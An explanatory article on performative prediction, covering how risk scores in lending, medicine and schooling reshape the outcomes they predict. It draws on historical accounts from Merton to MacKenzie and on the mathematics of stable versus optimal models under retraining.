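# Feedback loops when AI risk assessments change the systems they assess

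## How a risk score becomes part of what it measures

A risk score is a statistical or machine-learning model's estimate of how likely an outcome is, which someone uses to decide what to do. Banks score loan applicants for default, hospitals score patients for death or readmission, police forces score neighbourhoods for crime, and AI developers test their own models for dangerous behaviour. In each case, acting on the result can change what it describes. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. A feedback loop forms when the changed outcomes go into the data behind the next version of the score.

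*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, opens with the example of a bank loan. A bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. The review offers this as an illustration and does not measure how often it happens, but simple arithmetic shows how it can. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment is about $313 at 8% interest and about $372 at 20%. A household with $340 to spare each month can repay the loan at 8% but will fall behind at 20%.

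The loop has four steps. The model produces a score. The bank uses the score to make a decision, in this case what interest rate to charge. The decision changes the outcome, or changes what the bank records about it. Then the bank retrains the model on newer data, which include defaults that its own interest rates helped to cause. If a bank retrains every January on the past 24 months of loans, then two years after it starts using a score, its training data will no longer include any loans made before the score was in use.

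A risk score can affect what it measures only after deployment, when it begins to guide real decisions. If a bank computed scores for 1,000 borrowers, kept them secret and unused for a year, and then compared them with what the borrowers did, the scores would have changed nothing. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same distinction in 1954 between private and public predictions.

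### Discrimination and calibration

Lenders judge a score mainly by two properties. The first, discrimination, is how well the score ranks people who default above people who repay. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked defaulter has a higher score than a randomly picked repayer, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two borrowers with scores of 30% and 10% default, while three with scores of 20%, 5% and 4% repay. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

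A risk score is calibrated when predicted rates match observed rates, so about 20 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 20% should default. A score can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the example halves the predicted default rates but leaves the AUC at 0.83.

Analysts compute calibration and AUC from recorded outcomes, so a score that changes outcomes also changes its own measured performance. In an invented example, a bank gives 100 borrowers a default risk score of 20% and another 100 a score of 10%. If everyone paid 8% interest, 12 of the high-risk group and 10 of the low-risk group would default. The score would barely separate defaulters from other borrowers (AUC 0.53), and it would overstate the high-risk group's risk by eight percentage points. If the bank instead charged the high-risk group 20% interest and 20 of them defaulted, the score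 would be perfectly calibrated and its AUC would rise to 0.60, although the model hadn't changed. An analyst who saw only the finished loans would reasonably conclude that the model works, and a model retrained on those loans would give the same group a score of 20% again.

A risk score can be calibrated on outcomes it shapes, even within every subgroup an analyst might check, and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proves this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

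### Where the influence enters

The interest rate directly affects the outcome. It can also affect the model's later inputs, because a late payment at the higher rate goes onto the borrower's credit file, which supplies features (the facts about a person that a model uses) for the next score. Fybish and Susnjak, following a classification by Pagan and colleagues, treat these as separate loops, one through the outcome and one through the features, though a single loan can set off both.

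Refusing a loan has a different effect, because an applicant without a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. If a bank rejects the 200 applicants it scores as riskiest out of 1,000, it will have at most 800 outcomes for its next model. Some of the 200 might have repaid, but the bank can't tell from its own records, and any AUC it reports covers only the people it accepted. This is selective observation, which means recording outcomes only, or mainly, for cases that received attention or a chance because of their score. The score can shape the data in this way even if it has no effect on anyone's ability to repay.

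People also respond to being scored. An applicant who learns that a lender penalises high card balances might pay the cards down, which probably makes default less likely, or might move the debt somewhere the lender will not look, which leaves the risk of default unchanged. Machine-learning researchers call the study of such responses strategic classification. They usually assume that people change the features a model uses without changing their odds of default, which describes hiding debt much better than repaying it.

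Finally, risk scores can change what they measure when many users rely on similar ones. If most lenders in a town do so, an applicant whom one lender turns down will probably be turned down by the others, and a borrower with an expensive loan cannot refinance into a cheaper one. Across an economy, similar risk measures can loosen lending in good times and tighten it in bad times, which economists call procyclicality.

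A risk score is self-fulfilling if using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as with the interest rate, and self-defeating if using it makes the outcome less likely. The bank might have prevented the default if it had responded to the same high score with a smaller loan or a longer repayment period. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of a self-defeating prediction. A navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A self-defeating score looks wrong afterwards, sometimes because people used it to prevent the outcome it predicted.

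### Drift, biased records and Goodhart's law

Data drift is any change over time in the data a model receives, and most of it has nothing to do with the model. When a factory closes, for example, defaults in the town may rise from 8% to 12% whether or not anyone uses a risk score. Fybish and Susnjak call such changes external, or exogenous, and reserve the term performative drift for changes caused by the model's own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction. They note that data change for many reasons and that the theory of performative prediction isolates the effect of deployment.

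A rise in defaults looks the same in a spreadsheet whether a factory closure or the bank's own interest rates caused it, and the usual remedy in both cases is to retrain the model. Retraining helps after a factory closure because the bank needs to know the town's new default rate. If the bank's interest rates caused the rise, retraining builds the bank's own effect into the model as though it were a fact about the borrowers.

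Bias in historical data is a separate problem because it can exist before anyone deploys a score. If loan officers spent decades refusing applicants from certain streets, the bank's first model will be trained on a distorted record. The two problems differ more in timing than in kind, though, because the old record may itself be the result of a feedback loop involving loan officers' beliefs, and a new score can keep that loop going.

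Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. For example, when applicants hide card debt, low balances indicate that a borrower knows the rules rather than that the borrower is careful. The law does not cover the loan at 20% interest, where the score was self-fulfilling and matched the default rate more closely than it should have after the bank began to use it.

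### Older accounts of the same problem

People have worried for about a century that forecasts can change what they predict. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made economic forecasting impossible. Herbert Simon answered in 1954 with a proof that a correct public forecast can exist, as did Grunberg and Modigliani.

The best-known account is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, which describes a solvent bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton's definition is narrow and requires that the belief be false at the start and prompt behaviour that makes it come true. He also saw that whoever made the prediction can then cite the failed bank as evidence that they were right from the start. He called this a "reign of error", and the analyst with the file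 of finished loans is in the same position.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, and one of his examples includes something close to a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Some Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took the work that employers offered during strikes. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers. The right question to ask of a risk score is still whether changing the decision changes the outcome, although other changes in those industries over the same decades could also explain what Merton reported.

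In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) explicitly requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved wrongly think the belief merely reflects the facts. Biggs applies this test to another of Merton's own cases, in which white officials underfunded Black schools because they thought Black pupils were less able. If the officials were really motivated by hostility, they would have underfunded the schools whatever they thought of the pupils' ability, so the belief was a rationalisation and the case fails. Similarly, if an experienced loan officer would have charged an applicant 20% without the score, the high rate may well have caused the default, but the score did not. The term "self-fulfilling score" is looser than Biggs's definition in one respect, since it applies even when a bank knows exactly how its rates affect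 borrowers.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose warning helps bring about the killing it foretells. Merton had written that such effects occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Popper at first agreed that they distinguished the social sciences from other sciences, but later changed his mind. *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019) quotes an autobiographical passage in which he says they occur in biology too, without giving an example. The essay also argues that Oedipus is a poor model for social life because he does not know who his parents are and so cannot choose, whereas a student who hears a warning about an exam can decide to study. Many loan applicants are closer to Oedipus, because they see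 the interest rate but never learn their score.

The financier George Soros, who studied under Popper, built a general theory from this idea. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, distinguishes the cognitive function of thought, which is to understand the world, from its manipulative function, which is to change it. Reflexivity occurs when both operate at once. Whether it is raining does not depend on what anyone believes, so a belief about rain can be checked against the weather. Saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may then change the speaker's, so the facts no longer provide an independent check. This describes the problem with the bank's calibration figures well, since the defaults were supposed to test the score but the score influenced them. It is less complete as a theory of markets. *Reflexivity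 unpacked* argues that Soros largely ignores how far bubbles depend on market participants sharing the same mental models, which matters when many lenders rely on similar scores.

For Merton and Soros, the loop depends on what people think. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that a financial model built into procedures and software can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. This fits modern risk scores well, since a clerk can apply a cut-off without having an opinion about the applicant. MacKenzie uses the term "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where using a model makes the world more like the model, and "counterperformativity" for cases where it makes the world less like it.

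The central case in *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) is the 1973 Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. At first, prices on the new Chicago options exchange fitted the formula poorly, worse than those in the older New York market. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap was economically insignificant. Part of the reason was that traders carried printed sheets of the formula's prices, sold options that looked expensive by comparison and bought those that looked cheap, which pushed prices towards the sheets. This trading removed the discrepancies that economists looked for when testing the formula. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the fit worsened again. MacKenzie takes this as evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the formula was correct all along and traders slowly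 learned it.

The sociologist Kieran Healy is not fully persuaded. In *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006), he points out that easier credit, faster computers and the end of fixed commissions were also bringing markets closer to the formula's assumptions in those years, and that traders kept using the formula partly because it made them money. MacKenzie concedes much of this. He accepts that a before-and-after comparison cannot prove the effect, and that a formula giving double the right price would not have lasted, because its users would have lost money to traders who noticed.

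Loans differ from option prices in this last respect. A bank that overestimates borrowers' risk and charges them 20% may collect more interest from those who repay, and those who default seem to confirm its judgement. A rival lender would have to correct the error by offering the same borrowers 8%, but a rival that uses a similar score has no reason to make that offer.

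## The mathematics of predictions that change their target

A bank whose scores affect defaults may still want to publish a figure that turns out to be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Morgenstern thought this was impossible, because any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change economic activity and therefore the outcome it predicted. If the forecaster adjusted the figure to allow for this reaction, people would react to the adjusted figure instead.

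In their 1954 replies, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three showed that at least one forecast will still be right after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

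A hypothetical bank announces a single default risk, θ (theta), for all its borrowers and sets its interest rate to match. The share of borrowers who then default is p = 0.04 + 0.5θ. If the bank announces a risk of zero, 4% still default. Each extra percentage point of announced risk raises the interest rate enough to push another 0.5% of borrowers into default.

The actual default rate is above the announced forecast when the forecast is 0% (the actual rate is 4%) and below it when the forecast is 100% (the actual rate is 54%). If the actual rate changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in between. They are equal at 8%, because 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

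So Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast can never be correct, at least when reactions are continuous. But the 1954 argument doesn't provide a way to find the correct forecast or show that announcing it is desirable. If a bank announces a default rate of 8%, its forecast will be exactly right, but twice as many of its borrowers will default as would have if it had announced zero.

### The distribution map

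Machine learning researchers largely ignored this problem until Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) expressed it in the field's terms. The standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, whatever model the developer chooses. Perdomo et al. replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases after someone deploys the model θ.

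In their notation, θ stands for all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights a credit model gives to income and debt. The invented bank's model has only one parameter, which is also its prediction. Z is a single case, with features X and an outcome Y. For the bank, Y is 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and D(θ) is a population in which a fraction 0.04 + 0.5θ of borrowers default.

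The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly the model does on one case. A common choice is squared error, (Y − θ)². The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

"Risk" in this formula means average error, not the chance of default. The only difference from ordinary machine learning is that θ appears in the distribution as well as the loss, so changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases used to test them.

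A model can then be the best in two senses. It is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model fits the resulting data better. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. In the ordinary theory, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so the same model meets both definitions.

A bank can check for stability by collecting data under its current model, retraining, and seeing whether it gets the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it. The bank can't check for optimality this simply, because its records generally don't show how borrowers would have responded to a model it never used.

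### When retraining settles

Suppose the invented bank has data from before it used any score, when 4% of borrowers defaulted. It announces 4%, and 6% default. It retrains and announces 6%, and 7% default. It then announces 7%, and 7.5% default. With further retraining, both figures settle at 8%. To the bank's analysts, borrowers would seem to be getting slightly riskier each year, with the model slowly catching up.

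Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. They prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly people react to the model, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and β is its smoothness.

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), limits how far the data can move when the model changes. For every pair of models, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest total, counting each amount of probability multiplied by how far it is shifted, that turns one distribution into the other. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, it equals the difference between the two default rates, so the bank's ε is 0.5. Sensitivity probably depends on who makes the prediction. Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecast from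 several competing ones, and Hardt and others have since defined a measure of the predictor's influence, called performative power.

The other two symbols describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ (gamma), is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the data moves the best model only a little. Smoothness, β (beta), is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit. For squared error both are 2, because the slope of (Y − θ)² with respect to θ is −2(Y − θ), which changes by two for each unit of Y or θ. The condition is therefore ε < 1, which the bank meets.

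The proof shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. For the bank this factor is 0.5, so its distance from 8% halves with each retraining, from 4 percentage points to 2, 1 and 0.5. A procedure that always brings models closer together by a fixed factor leaves only one model unchanged, and it converges to that model from any starting point. If the bank retrained once a year, it would take six years to come within a tenth of a percentage point of 8%.

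Now suppose borrowers are three times as sensitive, so that p = 0.04 + 1.5θ, up to a maximum of 100%. Starting again from 4%, the announcements rise to 10%, 19%, 32.5%, 53% and 83%, then reach the cap, where everyone defaults. A correct forecast still exists, as the 1954 argument requires, but the only one is 100%.

Strong reactions can also stop retraining from settling. Suppose a bank offers help to borrowers with high risk scores, and the default rate is p = 0.20 − 1.5θ, with a minimum of zero, when the bank announces a rate of θ. If the bank announces 20%, the help prevents every default. It retrains on a year without defaults, announces 0% and withdraws the help, and 20% of borrowers default. The announcements will alternate between 20% and 0% forever, although an announcement of 8% would have been correct, because 8% would then have defaulted.

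Perdomo and colleagues prove that their condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. The need for strong convexity is surprising, since ordinary machine learning can do without it. In their example, the loss is βYθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome Y is always εθ. If Y is even slightly positive, the best choice is θ = −1. That makes Y negative, so the best choice becomes θ = 1. The model jumps from one extreme to the other however small ε is, because the loss does not penalise a large move made for a tiny gain.

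The process can also converge to a high default rate. For the invented bank, the stable default rate is 0.04 divided by one minus the slope, which is 8% when the slope is 0.5, 20% when it is 0.8, and 40% when it is 0.9. All three slopes satisfy the condition for convergence. At a slope of 0.9, the bank's model would settle and become perfectly calibrated, but ten times as many borrowers would default as if the bank had announced a prediction of zero.

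### Stable, accurate and good

The stable announcement of 8% does not have the lowest average squared error, which is the sum of two parts. The first, (p − θ)², measures how far the announcement is from the actual default rate. The second, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable individual borrowers are, and is small when almost all of them default or almost all repay. With the original slope of 0.5, the parts add up as follows.

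| Announced risk | Actual default rate | Error from a wrong rate | Error from unpredictable borrowers | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4% | 0.0016 | 0.0384 | 0.0400 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.0004 | 0.0564 | 0.0568 |
| 8% | 8% | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.0736 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.0036 | 0.1204 | 0.1240 |

The performatively optimal announcement is 0%, even though 4% of borrowers then default. The announced rate is slightly wrong, but announcing it leads to fewer defaults, which makes the population easier to predict. If the bank announces 8%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its total error is nearly twice as high.

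Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the data as they are now, from steering, which means changing the data to something easier to fit. On the bank's existing records, moving its forecast from 8% to 0% would raise the squared error from 0.0736 to 0.08. But announcing 0% reduces defaults, which lowers the error to 0.04. A forecaster rewarded for low squared error therefore has a reason to steer, though this doesn't establish that a trained forecaster would do so.

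In this example, steering happens to help borrowers, but with the slope of 1.5 it harms them. An announcement of 0% still leads to 4% defaults and an error of 0.04, while an announcement of 100% makes everyone default, so the error is zero. The 100% announcement is stable, calibrated and performatively optimal, although it produces the worst outcome for borrowers. Squared error rewards predictable outcomes, good or bad, so the bank would have to include the defaults themselves in its loss to avoid this. If the loss counted only defaults, the best announcement would be 0% for either slope, though a real bank would also count the interest it gave up.

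An example in the 2020 paper shows that optimizing for accuracy can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Two groups have outcome rates slightly above and below 50%, and a more extreme prediction pushes each group further in the direction predicted. Suppose the rates would be 60% and 40% if the model gave both groups a score of 50%, and each percentage point that a score moves away from 50% shifts that group's rate by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model then predicts about 63% and 37%, which match the actual rates. The performatively optimal model predicts 70% and 30%, while the actual rates are 65% and 35%. The optimal model has a lower squared error than the stable one, even though it overstates the gap between the groups and makes the actual gap wider.

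Perdomo and colleagues offer some reassurance in the form of a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The left side is the distance between the optimal model (PO) and the stable one (PS), and L_z is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. For the bank L_z is 1, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.5/2, or 50 percentage points. The true distance is 8 points, so the bound is too loose to help the bank much, but it shrinks in proportion to ε. If the slope ε were 0.01, the two announcements could be at most one point apart, and the bank could safely ignore the difference.

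Where the distinction does matter, the optimal model is usually much harder to find. The 2020 paper proves that performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges. This happens in the bank example when the slope is 0.8. If the announcement started at 90% and changed in small steps that each reduced the error, it would rise to 100% and stop there, with an error of 0.16. The best announcement, 0%, has an error of 0.04, but a small step towards it from 90% increases the error.

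It is also unclear how far anyone should try to find it. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes an "appraisal" view, which treats a prediction's influence as a possible benefit, from a "mitigation" view, which tries to counteract that influence. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and the second may throw away real benefits. In some cases the answer seems fairly clear. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) advise against building voters' reactions into an election forecast, even if this made it more accurate, because such a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

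### Borrowers who adapt to the model

So far the distribution map has come from the bank's interest rates, but it can also come from people adapting to the model. In the standard account of strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters gave in 2016, each applicant sees the bank's model and changes their features from x to the x′ that maximises the benefit of the score minus the cost of the change. D(θ) is the population after everyone has done this.

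Economists call this a Stackelberg game, a game in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the bank's best strategy is the performatively optimal model. A bank that simply retrains instead responds to the last round of gaming and never anticipates the next. Their theorem gave the first conditions under which such a bank would still end up close to the best strategy.

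They tested this in a simulation based on a public credit dataset with ten features for each of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the features: how much of their available credit they were using, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. The simulated bank used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants wanted the lowest possible predicted risk, but the penalty for changing a feature grew with the square of the change.

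With these assumptions, the best response is x′ = x − εθ. If the model puts a weight of 0.3 on credit use and ε is 2, every applicant reduces their reported credit use by 0.6 units. A higher ε means that gaming is easier, so ε again measures how strongly the data respond to the model.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Convergence extended to values of ε above the guaranteed range. A variant that takes one small step towards a better model each round, instead of retraining fully, also converged for small ε, although none of the values tested was low enough for its theorem to apply. In a smaller, two-feature version, retraining ended near the optimal model when ε was low and swung back and forth when it was high.

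The simulation tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about real applicants. It assumes a rule for how people respond. It also holds each person's default outcome fixed, as is usual in strategic classification, so it treats paying off a debt the same as hiding it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, who found that assuming everyone games a model perfectly implies sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do. If even a small fraction of people do not respond strategically, the stable points can disappear. The performatively optimal models under this assumption also impose the highest "social burden", roughly the effort qualified people must make to be accepted, within a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour. For example, a bank that expects every applicant to exaggerate sets very strict requirements, which honest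 applicants must also meet.

Performative prediction partly avoids these difficulties by assuming less about people. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory assumes only that the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas the strategic models start from what each person wants. This makes the theory more general but unable to predict ε for a new case, so someone has to measure it.

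### Accurate forecasts without continuity

It is a strong assumption that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions, because many institutions act on a cut-off. A school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. The outcome can then jump when a prediction crosses the threshold, and the 1954 argument no longer works. In an extreme example from the 2020 paper, the event always happens if the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. No forecast can be right, and repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100%.

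Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated even when every fixed forecast would be wrong, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any forecast over 50%. Every fixed forecast is then wrong by one point. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly more than 50%, the errors cancel out on average, and no test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike can detect a problem.

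The general method handles one case at a time. Before each forecast, an algorithm uses its past errors on similar cases to pick a number at which those errors, weighted by similarity, balance out. After n cases, the final predictor randomly picks one of the n rules used so far and applies it. The guarantee for such algorithms holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to make the forecaster do badly. People's reactions to a forecast can be no worse than that, so the guarantee also holds when forecasts change outcomes, and Perdomo needs no assumption about continuity.

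The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. For ten calibration tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 cases and about 1.2 points after a million. The algorithm also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. That may be practical for clicks on a website, but a lender would wait years for each loan to finish. The result covers only predictions that change outcomes, so it doesn't apply when applicants change their features.

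Perdomo uses the coin-tossing example to show that a calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The event happens half the time and the forecast is always about 50%, so the squared error is about 0.25, which is practically the worst result available. If the forecaster had always announced 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01. Always announcing 100% would have done equally well.

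Perdomo also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes judged by squared error, a predictor that passes a suitable set of calibration tests is performatively stable. This connects the newer theory to the question Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked in the 1950s, whether a forecast could match the outcome it caused. It can, under even weaker conditions than they thought. But matching the outcome only makes a forecast stable, and a stable forecast can be the worst one available.

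### Which assumptions still bind

The original theory assumed a convex loss, a population with no memory, and a single institution whose exact parameters determine how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how later researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions.

Convexity was an obstacle because the loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people respond only to a model's predictions, so two networks that give every applicant the same score produce the same data, however different their parameters are. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of squared error for any network. This version of the theorem needs a different measure of distance between distributions, because convergence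 can fail with the earth mover's distance. Other researchers have dropped convexity altogether, but they can prove only that retraining reaches an approximately stable model.

In the basic theory, a population's response to a new model doesn't depend on earlier models. Brown and colleagues replaced D(θ) with a map that also depends on the previous distribution. Suppose that only half of the invented bank's borrowers respond to a new announcement each year, and the rest behave as the whole population did the year before. The default rate then rises from 4% to 5%, 5.75% and 6.3% in successive years. It still ends at 8%, but the gap to that level shrinks by a quarter each year instead of a half. Such a slow loop would be easier to mistake for ordinary drift.

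When several institutions' models affect each other's data, retraining still converges under suitable conditions. But Piliouras and Yu found that institutions sharing one population can also produce chaotic dynamics, in which the models never settle.

Data requirements have fallen as well. The 2020 theorem for finite samples required a number of cases that grew exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and one outcome, with ε at 0.5 and a target distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 200 trillion cases per round, up to a constant factor. Mendler-Dünner and others later proved that a model can converge even if it is updated after every case, under much the same conditions on ε. This takes many deployments, but an institution that finds deployment burdensome can update less often if it collects more data each time.

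The main remaining constraint is the expense of deployment. To learn D(θ) directly, a bank would have to lend under many different models and wait for the results each time, which would be slow and costly, and could be unethical if some of the models were expected to cause defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map in this way. Most experiments take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond, as the 2020 simulation did. An institution can instead use data from a few deployments to fit a mathematical model of how people respond, and optimise against that, but its results will depend on having chosen roughly the right kind of model.

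Researchers also know little about what people respond to, since few applicants know the parameters of a bank's model. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it quite realistic that applicants have only imprecise knowledge, and say existing work has no conclusive way to handle this. They also note that the field lacks standard benchmarks, so its methods are hard to compare.

These problems are least severe when a prediction changes the outcome but does not change the features it was based on. A warning that a pupil may not graduate can bring extra teaching, which may change whether the pupil graduates but can't change the past grades used to make the warning. Researchers can then compare pupils who had similar records but different warnings, and most of the real evidence comes from such comparisons.

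## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating scores in hospitals and schools

Hospitals usually adopt a risk score because it ranked past patients well, and they tend to trust it if it keeps ranking new patients well. The check on new patients can mislead them, because a score can worsen patients' outcomes and raise its AUC at the same time. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

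### A harmful score with a rising AUC

Their main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Its researchers use past records to build a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the only patients it was helping.

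Suppose, for example, that the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 40 of the fast group and 60 of the slow group survive for six months. After it stops treating the fast group, only 20 of them survive, while 60 of the slow group still do. For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of two shares, the share of survivors who had the better score and the share of patients who died who had the worse one. At first both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%) had fast-growing ones. The AUC rises to 0.71, so the score appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

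In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect the treatment to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite this as a real example of using survival forecasts to decide treatment, but they don't show that it has caused deaths. Whether it has depends on how much those patients would have benefited from treatment, which a survival forecast doesn't measure.

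### When a change in AUC indicates harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score "self-fulfilling" if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This differs from the usual meaning, since even a score that changes nothing qualifies. They call a score harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes with it than under the earlier treatment policy.

The proofs assume a simplified hospital where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the score is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the patients on one side of a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't reduce either group's chance of survival, and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the score's AUC cannot fall after deployment. But if doctors previously treated everyone, patients with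 a poor outlook lose a treatment that may have been helping them. These results hold however well the score ranked patients before deployment, so a hospital cannot rule out this harm by requiring a high AUC in advance.

The same researchers calculated what would happen for many combinations of risk and treatment effect, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some scores were harmful even though their AUC held steady or rose, and this didn't require extreme treatment effects or large differences in how well the treatment worked in the two groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

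Only one group's treatment changes in this setting. If the AUC rises, the two groups' outcomes have moved apart, and if it falls, they have moved closer together or reversed order. An analyst who knows which group's treatment changed can then tell whether that group is better or worse off.

| Whom doctors treat under the score | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises, the score was | If the AUC falls, the score was |
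| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The patients who lost treatment already had the worse outlook, so the gap in outcomes between the groups could widen only if those patients did even worse. In the bottom row, high-risk patients start receiving a treatment, and a falling AUC means fewer of them had the bad outcome.

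For testing new scores, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the score, and they don't recommend using the table. The table is for hospitals that deployed a score without proper testing and want to know whether it did harm.

Even then, it depends on the hospital having treated all patients the same way before the score was introduced, which many won't have done. If doctors had been treating half their patients according to their own judgement, the score might lead them to treat fewer high-risk patients and more low-risk ones, and a single AUC could not separate the two effects. A new drug or a different mix of patients could also change the AUC while the score was in use.

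### Calibration before and after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration exposes a problem that doesn't show up in the AUC. The score gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival. This was accurate while the centre treated everyone, but only 20% survived once the centre acted on the score.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a score is calibrated on historical data, and a hospital then uses it to decide which patients to treat. The score stays calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the outcome. In the simple hospital, this follows because each group has its own score. If that score matches the group's outcome rate both before and after deployment, the rate can't have changed.

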